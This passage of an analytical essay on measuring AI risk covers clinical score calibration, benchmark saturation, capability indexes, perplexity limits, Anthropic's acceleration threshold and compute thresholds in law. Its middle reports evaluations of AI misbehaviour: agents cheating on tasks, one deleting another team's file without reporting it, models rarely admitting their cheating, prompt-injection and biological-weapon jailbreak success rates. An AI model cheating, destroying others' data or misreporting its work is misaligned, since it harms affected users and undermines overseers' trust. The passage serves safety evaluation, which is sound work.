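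*Validation is not enough*, a 2026 study of deployed clinical AI systems, reports the same pattern in several of them. Calibration deteriorated earlier and further than discrimination, and the AUC stayed acceptable for long periods, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have had no warning. But the deterioration was more closely associated with missing or delayed data than with changes in the patients, so the study is weak evidence about what happens when the whole population becomes sicker.

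A model's ranking can be very good even when its predicted risks are very wrong. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* describes a model that predicts which thyroid cancers will resist radioactive iodine. On patients from a different place, its AUC was close to 0.90, but only about 61 cases occurred for every 100 it predicted. Its calibration slope, which should be 1, was 0.304, a sign that its predictions were much too extreme. If the slope had been the only fault, a predicted risk of 95% would have meant a real risk of 71%, and 5% would have meant 29%.

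Some scores don't drift this way. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review, cites a study of hospital readmissions in which the calibration slopes of a simple regression stayed close to 1 on later patients, while those of more complex models built from decision trees fell to between 0.88 and 0.93.

When calibration does drift, statisticians can often repair it without changing the ranking. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* used Platt scaling to do this for small sets of sepsis and delirium data. The method fits an S-shaped curve that converts each score into the observed frequency of the outcome. As long as the curve is strictly increasing, patients stay in the same order, so the stated risks improve and the AUC stays the same.

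Turning a ranking into probabilities of harm requires a record of outcomes, which AI developers lack for catastrophes. A developer could therefore have a good ranking of its models and still be unable to estimate from it how likely each one is to cause a catastrophe.

Even where outcome data exist, acting on a score can distort them. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* points out that a model can lose accuracy because doctors use it. If they treat the patients it flags, fewer of those patients come to harm, and the model seems to have overestimated their risk. Safeguards on an AI model with a high risk score would have a similar effect.

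### The SOFA score and the ventilator shortage

The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) scores each of six organ systems from 0 to 4, with higher scores for worse function. A European working group developed it in 1994 to describe the condition of intensive-care patients with sepsis. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many American hospitals planned to use it to decide who would get a ventilator if supplies ran short. According to *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality*, one survey of 26 ventilator policies found that 20 included SOFA.

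Raschke and colleagues (2021) found that the score barely separated survivors from non-survivors among critically ill COVID-19 patients. A likely reason is that even critical COVID-19 was mostly failure of a single organ, the lungs, as *Development and Internal Validation of a New Prognostic Model* summarises their argument. The same article describes a study of 15,112 patients at 86 American centres, in which the score before intubation predicted death poorly, worse than age alone.

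Other studies reached very different results. In *Serial SOFA‐score trends in ICU‐admitted COVID‐19 patients as predictor of 28‐day mortality*, every patient needed mechanical ventilation, and the first SOFA score had an AUC of 0.57, little better than chance. *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score and Mortality Prediction* reports an AUC of 0.883 for 320 patients with severe respiratory distress, of whom only 111 were intubated. A Romanian study, *Predictive Value of SOFA and qSOFA for In-Hospital Mortality in COVID-19 Patients*, found an AUC of 0.80 among 133 patients admitted to one hospital.

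The mix of patients probably explains much of the disagreement. In the study of 320 patients, everyone with a score below 2 survived and everyone above 11 died. Comparisons between such patients are easy and raise the AUC, but a doctor with one ventilator left chooses among people who all need it. Among only those patients, the easy comparisons are gone and the AUC falls, even though the score works as before. This was not a controlled comparison, and the Romanian result rests on only about 18 deaths, but the 0.57 figure comes from the patients most like those the ventilator policies were meant for.

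A general rise can have the same effect by leaving few mild cases to compare with. It can also push one component of a score to its maximum while the total stays well below its own. The lungs can contribute at most 4 of SOFA's 24 points, so if every patient's lungs are failing and most of their other organs still work, their totals will be similar although none is near 24. COVID-19 damaged other organs too, but the score's cut-offs may not have reflected that damage properly.

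Averaging the score over a patient's whole stay raised the AUC from 0.57 to 0.77. But the average includes days when a dying patient's organs were already failing, and someone deciding who gets a ventilator today doesn't have those later scores.

### How many AI tests still separate the leading models?

AI benchmarks have no deaths or recoveries to check against, but researchers can still test whether the leading models' scores differ by more than chance. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) did this for 60 widely used text benchmarks. For each one, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models by its standard error, then converted this ratio, R, into an index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the leaders become impossible to separate. Twenty-nine benchmarks scored at least 0.7, which the researchers call high saturation, and 14 of those scored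 at least 0.9.

The figure of 29 depends heavily on a choice in the formula. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, the researchers used the square root of the number of questions rather than the number itself, so a test with 100 questions counts as if it had ten. A 100-question test on which the best model scores 60% and the fifth-best 50% then has an index of 0.82, which counts as highly saturated. With the full 100 questions, its index would be 0.13, which is low. Using the full number can only lower the index, so the square root gives a higher count than the full number would.

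Repeating the analysis with the full number of questions hardly changed the order of the benchmarks from least to most saturated, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But only 11 of the 60 benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. The results are therefore safer to use for comparing how saturated benchmarks are than for counting how many are saturated.

Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. This partly follows from the formula, since more questions mean a smaller standard error, but binomial variance also leads one to expect it in practice. Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, rising from 43% of those released within the past two years to 55% of those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the questions secret made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private,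 so a real benefit could easily have been missed.

The leading models can also tie at a low score because none of them can do the task yet. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and a stagnant benchmark can become useful again when one model improves. Their index doesn't reliably separate stagnation from saturation, because it uses the highest score so far as the ceiling.

### Requiring a model to be right every time

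Some tests that look saturated still separate models when scored more strictly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each family is based on a question that at least one of five earlier models got wrong at least once in four tries.

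The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%, with scores ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score.

Some of the widening from a two-point spread to a 12-point spread is only arithmetic, so the larger spread is less informative than it looks. If a model's tries are independent, a 96% chance of success on each try becomes an 85% chance of four successes in a row, and a 98% chance becomes 92%. Raising scores to the fourth power can't reorder the models, because a higher score always stays higher, and it magnifies the sampling error about as much as the gap.

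Consistency adds information only when models fail in different patterns. Suppose two models each score 97% on 100 tasks. One fails the same three tasks every time, and the other has a 3% chance of failing any task on any try. If each task is tried four times, the first model gets 97 tasks right every time and the second gets only about 89. The first is much easier to work with because its users can learn which three tasks to avoid.

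Which scoring rule is better depends on the harm. Somebody attacking a computer system can usually try again, so a test of attack skills should count one success in several tries, as ExploitBench does. A safeguard has to hold every time, so a test of safeguards should require success on every try. On Humanity's First Exam, the five best models all scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, but the same answers put them 12 points apart when every try had to succeed.

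The exam does not test dangerous capabilities, and its ranking mostly reflects how well models see, since errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The researchers also selected questions that earlier models had failed, so the scores are weak evidence of how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

### Why the most capable model need not be the most dangerous

A test could rank models perfectly by capability and still rank them wrongly by risk, because harm also depends on who can use a model, how well its safeguards work and how it behaves. For example, OpenAI made GPT-6.2 Astra less dangerous by correcting an early version that had helped people evade DNA screening, presumably without changing how much biology the model knew.

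The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures some of these other things. One of its tests gives AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and records how often they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

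| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol have the lowest rates in this table. A ranking by hacking ability would instead put them among the most dangerous models, because OpenAI gives them its highest rating for cybersecurity.

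The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a compatible conclusion from its own tests, finding that cheating depended substantially on how developers had trained a model and "not just raw capability", as quoted in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Asking the models about cheating was no substitute for observing them, since they described their attempts as wrong less than half the time when AISI asked.

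The institute's figures also favour a different company. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, in The Next Web, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of 475 runs, while three OpenAI models cheated in 11.4% to 14.1%. The institute tested older models on hacking tasks, so its figures don't contradict Gray Swan's. Some of the differences are also small. The 3.5-point gap between Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol is 1.7 standard errors by the binomial formula, which is below the usual threshold for statistical significance.

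Gray Swan's ranking is imprecise in the middle too. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its position just ahead of Gemini 4 Neon could be luck, but the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be luck.

The harm a model does also depends on how much damage its cheating causes, as well as how often it cheats. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost 80 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, so the two would be equally harmful per run if Astra's cheating did almost 80 times as much damage on average. That seems unlikely when an agent is tidying up files, but it is easier to imagine when an agent can break into hardened systems, as OpenAI's agents showed they could in July when they attacked Hugging Face during a test.

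The order changes again for prompt injection attacks, in which somebody hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon resisted these attacks best, with 2.3% and 2.5% of attacks succeeding, according to Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026). Attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded 94.3% of the time. A company whose agents read strangers' emails might reasonably prefer a Gemini 4 model to one that cheats less.

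Gray Swan also measures how often a single attempt to get help with biological weapons gets past a model's safeguards. The rate was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon, so an attempt was about half as likely to succeed with Astra. If attempts were independent, someone who made 20 of them would have a 45% chance of succeeding at least once with Astra and a 72% chance with Neon. After 200 attempts, the chance would be above 99% for both. Astra would still rank as the safer model, but whether the company noticed the failed attempts and closed the account would matter much more than the difference between the models.

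## Capability indexes and thresholds on the rate of progress

When a test saturates, developers usually replace it with a harder one, which leaves no direct way to compare new models with older ones that took only the old test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so the problem recurs. A capability index is meant to solve it by using many tests of different difficulty to place models on a single scale. The scale has no maximum, so it might still distinguish models after all of them have passed any one test.

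### How models that never took the same test can share a scale

The method comes from psychology and education, where researchers call it item response theory. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* explains that it assumes people and test questions have positions on a continuum that nobody can observe directly. The aim is to work out each person's position from their answers. For AI models, the chance of success on a test is

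P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. Taking the logarithm of the odds of success gives a simpler form:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a(θ − b).

Suppose three models have taken two tests, and a is 1 for both tests.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
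|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | not taken |
| Y | 88% | 27% |
| Z | not taken | 73% |

The formula uses only differences, so we can set the easy test's difficulty to 0. X scored 50% on it, so X's ability is also 0. Y's 88% on the easy test has log-odds of 2, so Y's ability is 2. Y's 27% on the hard test has log-odds of −1, so that test is one unit above Y, at 3. Z's 73% on the hard test has log-odds of 1, so Z is one unit above that test, at 4.

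X and Z have no test in common, but they now have abilities of 0 and 4. The formula also predicts that Z would score about 98% on the easy test and X about 5% on the hard one, and both predictions could be checked.

The comparison between X and Z depends entirely on Y. If each test has 100 questions, Y's score of 88% on the easy test gives its position with a standard error of 0.3 units. If Y had scored 99%, the standard error would be 1.0, and any error in Y's position would carry over to Z's. A model links two tests best when neither is trivial for it. Real indexes include many linking models, but they also require estimating *a* for each test, which takes more data.

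### Epoch's index and Anthropic's version

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this method to many benchmark results. Epoch AI scores only models with results on at least four benchmarks, and it sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. It estimates everything together, so a model's score can shift slightly when Epoch adds new results for other models. Some of the results come from developers, who may report only the favorable ones. Epoch reduces this bias by running tests itself and using independent leaderboards, but it can't stop developers from training their models to do well on particular benchmarks.

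Anthropic has its own version, called AECI. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own, according to *Epoch AI*, a page in hugobowne's notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card. Few results connect the private benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

A single number also hides how much a model's ability varies between fields. Epoch AI gives the example of a model whose maths results match an index score of 160 but whose weaker results elsewhere lower its overall score to 155. Another model could score 155 by performing at that level in every field, so two models with the same score aren't necessarily interchangeable.

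An index of general ability could mislead even more as a risk score. Epoch warns that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their field, so a model built for biology could get a modest score and still be dangerous. Epoch also publishes separate indexes for fields such as cybersecurity. These are closer to what a risk assessor needs, but they still measure what a model can do rather than the harm that will follow.

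### What the scale leaves undetermined

The formula would predict the same test scores if we added 100 to every ability and difficulty in the example, or if we doubled every ability and difficulty and halved every a. Test results therefore can't determine the scale's zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets them by fixing the scores of two models. Epoch estimates that leading models improve by about 0.6 a year on average, but this figure can't be meaningfully compared with the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 because it is in different units.

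The index's formula doesn't include any measure of harm, so a score of 150 doesn't correspond to any level of danger. An index can support a queue decision about which model to examine first. To use it for a gate decision, a developer would have to find the score at which models begin to enable some specific harm. Developers lack the outcome data to do this, as they do for any other threshold for catastrophic risk.

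The spacing between scores is less arbitrary than the zero or the unit, but it still depends on the assumption that ability and success are related by a logistic curve. Epoch says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. If the true curve has a different shape, the order of the models could be right while the distances between them are wrong.

#### When every test saturates

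Although an index has no maximum, the tests it uses have maximum scores. Suppose the hardest available test has 100 questions and a difficulty of 3, with a equal to 1. A model that scores 95% has an estimated ability of 5.9, and one that scores 99% has 7.6. The formula gives no finite estimate for a model that scores 100%. A model with an ability of 7.6 would get a perfect score 37% of the time, and one with 9.9 would get it 90% of the time. The gap between those two abilities is larger than the gap between X and Y, yet both models could easily get a perfect score.

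Statisticians can keep the estimate finite by assuming in advance how abilities are distributed, but if every test is saturated, the top models' scores come mostly from that assumption. Epoch guards against a mild form of this problem in its field-specific indexes by requiring models to score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks.

Mistakes in an answer key can distort the measured distances between models before a test reaches its ceiling. Understanding AI reports that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so even a perfect model should score only about 93.5%. The two models are 0.37 log-odds units apart if the maximum score is taken to be 100%, but 0.81 apart if it is 93.5%. An index that ignored the errors would therefore miss more than half of the improvement.

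An index therefore postpones saturation for as long as somebody keeps supplying harder tests. It also shows when they are needed. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, another of hugobowne's pages, explains that models and benchmarks share the scale, so anyone can see which benchmarks now lie below a model's level.

### Time horizons

METR, the evaluator that reviewed Anthropic's staff survey, measures capability in human working time, a unit that has meaning outside the tests. It times human experts on tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In METR's original study, this 50% time horizon was about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 for the leading models.

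Time horizons and index scores rise together. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would mean tasks about 16 times as long. Task length is easier to picture than index points, but it doesn't measure how much harm a model could do with the extra time.

The longest tasks in the set limit what METR can measure. Suppose they take people 16 hours and a model completes 80% of them. Its horizon must be longer than 16 hours, but how much longer depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If each doubling of length halves the odds of success, the horizon is 64 hours. If each doubling cuts the odds to a quarter, it is 32 hours. For a model that completes 95% of the longest tasks, the same two assumptions give about 300 and 70 hours.

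At that point, the estimate becomes an extrapolation from shorter tasks. Adding longer tasks would fix this, but METR would have to time people on them. A single attempt at a 64-hour task takes an expert eight working days, and a new model may come out before enough experts have finished.

### Perplexity as a yardstick for limits

OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, a measure that needs no test questions. It shows how well a model predicts text after pre-training and before reinforcement learning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for it in an essay on November 22, 2026, and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on November 30.

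At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to the word fragment that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln(probability), and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to resolve open maths problems once it reached about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 had a perplexity of 2.7, meaning it was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely fragments, and perplexity fell to 2.1 for the later models.

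Perplexity can detect even tiny improvements because a long text contains a vast number of small predictions, so scores won't bunch up the way they do on a 60-question test. It can't fall indefinitely, because some text is unpredictable, but it has no pass mark that models soon clear. It also reflects improvements in training methods that a limit on training compute would miss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason but is not sure it is the right measure.

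Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on common limits and not cross the first one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Deciding whether they can proceed therefore requires a perplexity value that marks a real change in danger.

#### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. Kaplan also published Anthropic's loss curve. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the curves fall but can't tell which model has the lower loss.

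The main objection is that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces figures from Kaplan's article for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Loss after pre-training | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are 15.5 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, but o3 scores 12 points higher. A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through the two stronger models. The pattern is similar but smaller among Anthropic's models, where three successive Sonnet models have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

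Kaplan also argues that developers could change the number by training a model differently or reformatting the test. A limit might also lead developers who couldn't improve pre-training to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan says "may be a more dangerous path".

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download, Epoch's index rose 52% as fast at a fixed perplexity as it did for the best open models overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If that ratio also held for the leading companies, the limit would roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure the ratio would hold, especially once a limit left developers with no other way to improve.

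A limit would also recreate label saturation. Companies that obeyed it would tend to train up to the agreed value, so their models would have nearly the same perplexity even as reinforcement learning made their actual abilities diverge. Similar perplexities would be acceptable if the limit only had to restrain pre-training, but they would be a poor guide to which model was most dangerous.

The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's essays provides for outside checks, whereas Kaplan proposes placing independent evaluators inside the companies. Such an evaluator could measure every company's models on the same secret text, which would solve the problem of comparing models across companies but not the problem of reinforcement learning. Kaplan would address that by combining several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI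 research.

### A threshold on speed

Models that keep improving will eventually cross any threshold on their level of capability, but they may never cross one on their rate of improvement. If the best model's index score rises by 15 points every year, the rate is constant, so a threshold on it would flag only a change in the trend.

Anthropic has a threshold for the rate of AI progress and another for models that could replace all of its researchers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now defines the first as AI capabilities as a whole improving at double the expected rate, and at double the fastest rate that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that the automation of research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration.

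In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Doubling the rate of progress would mean fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold improvement.

#### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Claude was already writing a "large majority" of the code added to the company's production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

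METR read the private version of the report, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version's central estimate as just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures for one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

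METR's complaint is reasonable. "Less than two" covers everything from no acceleration to 1.99, the same fault METR had found with "unlikely" in the staff survey. Readers of the public report could not tell that the estimate was just below the threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

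#### METR's estimate

METR published a broader study on the same day, November 5. Its staff had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and had held about fifteen interviews with employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the method, using figures from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

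| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, before adding recent unreleased models | about 1.7 times |
| Anthropic's index, METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

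The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from assumptions about how difficulty is distributed among the tasks, which affect the spacing of the scale. Suppose a developer's best models score 120, 130 and 150 in successive years, so the pace in points doubles from 10 a year to 20. If each point above 130 represents only half as much real improvement as a point below it, the real pace is constant, though the models rank in the same order. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives METR tried fitted the data about equally well, so the test results can't be used to determine which spacing is right.

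A ratio of speeds doesn't depend on the scale's zero point or unit, which makes it safer than a threshold such as "150 points". It does depend on the spacing between scores, so an index used for a threshold on speed has to space models correctly as well as rank them.

The choice of baseline also matters, because Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which may exaggerate the later increase. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

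Progress can also speed up for reasons other than automated research. Epoch AI found that growth in its index accelerated by 90%, almost a doubling, in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. This was long before anyone could have credited AI with most of the research, and Anthropic's attribution rule is meant to exclude such cases. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so it falls almost entirely in the faster period, and the recent acceleration was in addition to the earlier one.

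METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI would have contributed 0.8 and everything else 0.2. Without AI the pace would have been 1.2, so AI would have multiplied it by about 1.7. This would still satisfy Anthropic's rule, which requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but it called the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share.

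#### How much faster must researchers be?

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling researchers' work. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

Anthropic gives the example of an 81-fold improvement in a year. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold. That is three triplings in a year, or three times the previous rate of progress. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple economic model that weights labour and experiments equally, the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of their product. Tripling that rate with no extra computing power for experiments therefore takes nine times as much labour.

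Cotra's range is four to nine times, rising to about ten because the easiest discoveries are made first. That is close to the twelvefold speed-up Anthropic employees reported in informal polls, but METR considered those polls very loose evidence. The calculation also depends heavily on the equal weights. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Merging eight times as much code doesn't mean doing eight times as much research, but every economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree.

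If these estimates are roughly right, a company could have several times as much research labour and still be below Anthropic's threshold. The threshold would then be a late warning. Anthropic's policy does describe it as a dramatic acceleration, and suggests that earlier thresholds with milder requirements might be sensible.

#### What the public can't check

Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information from METR's study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers accelerate AI research, which may well be true.

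But readers have only the index, and reasonable methods applied to it give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's confidence in "about twice" rests partly on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen, some of which even they could plausibly interpret in several ways. Anthropic did allow METR to say where the redactions affected its conclusions, which makes the study more trustworthy, but nobody outside the two organizations can repeat it.

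Press coverage also left out much of the uncertainty. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Scripps News, opens with the statement that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

### Does a threshold on speed escape saturation?

A threshold on the rate of progress avoids the simplest kind of saturation. Steady progress eventually pushes every new model past a fixed capability level, but it doesn't push a developer past a threshold on speed. Anthropic's models passed one dangerous-capability test after another while the company still judged that its rate of progress had not doubled. If Anthropic has now crossed the threshold, steady progress alone can't explain it.

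However, the ambiguity is now mostly about the baseline, the spacing of the scale and the role of AI, rather than the level of capability. In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR thought it plausible that July's models had already met it. Cotra, reading METR's study and Anthropic's policy, concluded that the company had crossed it. This is the zone of ambiguity again, and better tests alone wouldn't end the disagreement, because it is partly about what counts as doubling.

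Speed also takes time to measure. Epoch's interval for Gemini 3 Pro's index score ran from 151.5 to 158.4, about seven points. If a developer's pace doubles from 15 points a year to 30, its best model is only five points above the old trend after four months, a gap smaller than the interval's width. By then the developer has made eight months of progress at the old pace. Data from several models would help, but the developer has to train them first. If the hardest tests saturate in the meantime, the index will understate the newest models' gains and miss some of the acceleration. METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

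In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. The share of research performed by AI is a more direct measure that doesn't depend on the spacing of an index, but it can't exceed 100%. If it rose from 90% to 99%, the human share would fall tenfold, from 10% to 1%, while the published figure rose by only nine points. Reporting the human share would make that change easier to see.

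Because the threshold is hard to measure, a sensible company would put safeguards in place before it was sure of the crossing, so that the exact date mattered less. Anthropic has partly done so. By April 2026 it had launched the ambitious security research projects that the policy lists among the measures for this threshold. It also let METR examine its data before deciding that it had to.

Once the rate of progress has permanently doubled, however, the threshold can't distinguish between later models. Anthropic would already be past it with every new model, whether progress was two or five times as fast as before. To tell those rates apart, Anthropic would need another, higher threshold, which would have the same problems with baseline and spacing and leave even fewer months to measure it.

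## Relative cut-offs compared with absolute limits

Regulators can use a relative cut-off, which flags models by their position among peers, such as the top tenth of models or every model within a factor of ten of the largest. It doesn't saturate, because if capabilities rise evenly across all models, it still flags the same ones. But it doesn't show whether the models below it are safe.

### Reviewing the top tenth and clearing the rest

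Suppose ten companies each want to release a model, and a government office has time to review only one. Each model has some chance per year of enabling a catastrophe, and a review always leads to safeguards that remove that chance. The government considers a yearly chance above 0.1% unacceptable for any model. The table compares these ten models with ten later ones that are each 20 times as risky.

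| | First ten models | Later ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest model | 0.5% | 10% |
| The other nine | 0.01% to 0.09% | 0.2% to 1.8% |
| Models above the 0.1% limit | 1 | 10 |
| Chance that at least one of the nine enables a catastrophe | 0.45% | 8.7% |

In both cases the office should review the riskiest model, which accounts for just over half of the expected catastrophes. This queue decision depends only on the order of the models, which hasn't changed.

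Whether to release the other nine models is a gate decision. Clearing them was reasonable at first, because each was below the limit. Among the later models, even the safest has twice the acceptable risk. An office that kept reviewing the top tenth and clearing the rest would release nine unacceptable models, and the ranking would not show that they exceed the limit.

If the office reviews one model and lets the companies release the others in the meantime, the effect is the same as clearing the others, even if the office never decides to do so.

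A relative cut-off can also be too strict. If all ten models were a hundred times safer than the first ten, one of them would still be in the top tenth for risk. Reviewing it would waste a little time, but refusing it permission would block a harmless product.

A model's relative position arguably matters, at least for hacking, because defenders can use AI models to find and fix flaws. An ability that was alarming a year ago may do less damage once defenders have fixed the flaws it could find, so the danger depends partly on how far a new model is ahead of the ones they already have. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, because people's vulnerability to disease can't be patched like software. Even for hacking, someone has to check that defenders have kept up.

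### Compute lines in law

Laws on advanced AI mostly use a fixed threshold based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, and models trained with more compute tend to be more capable.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its provider then has extra duties, including testing the model, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk or change the threshold.

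AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI. The state laws set their compute threshold at 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards that total, as well as the original training.

Crossing one of these lines doesn't stop a release but mainly determines who has to produce evidence, and a regulator could reasonably make that choice by rank. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policies, since acting too early could entrench bad rules and acting too late could leave people exposed. But a model below the line is normally exempt from the duties that come with crossing it. The exemption is itself a minor decision to let a model through,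 and it is safe only if models below the line really are less dangerous, as the law assumes.

### How many models will cross a fixed line?

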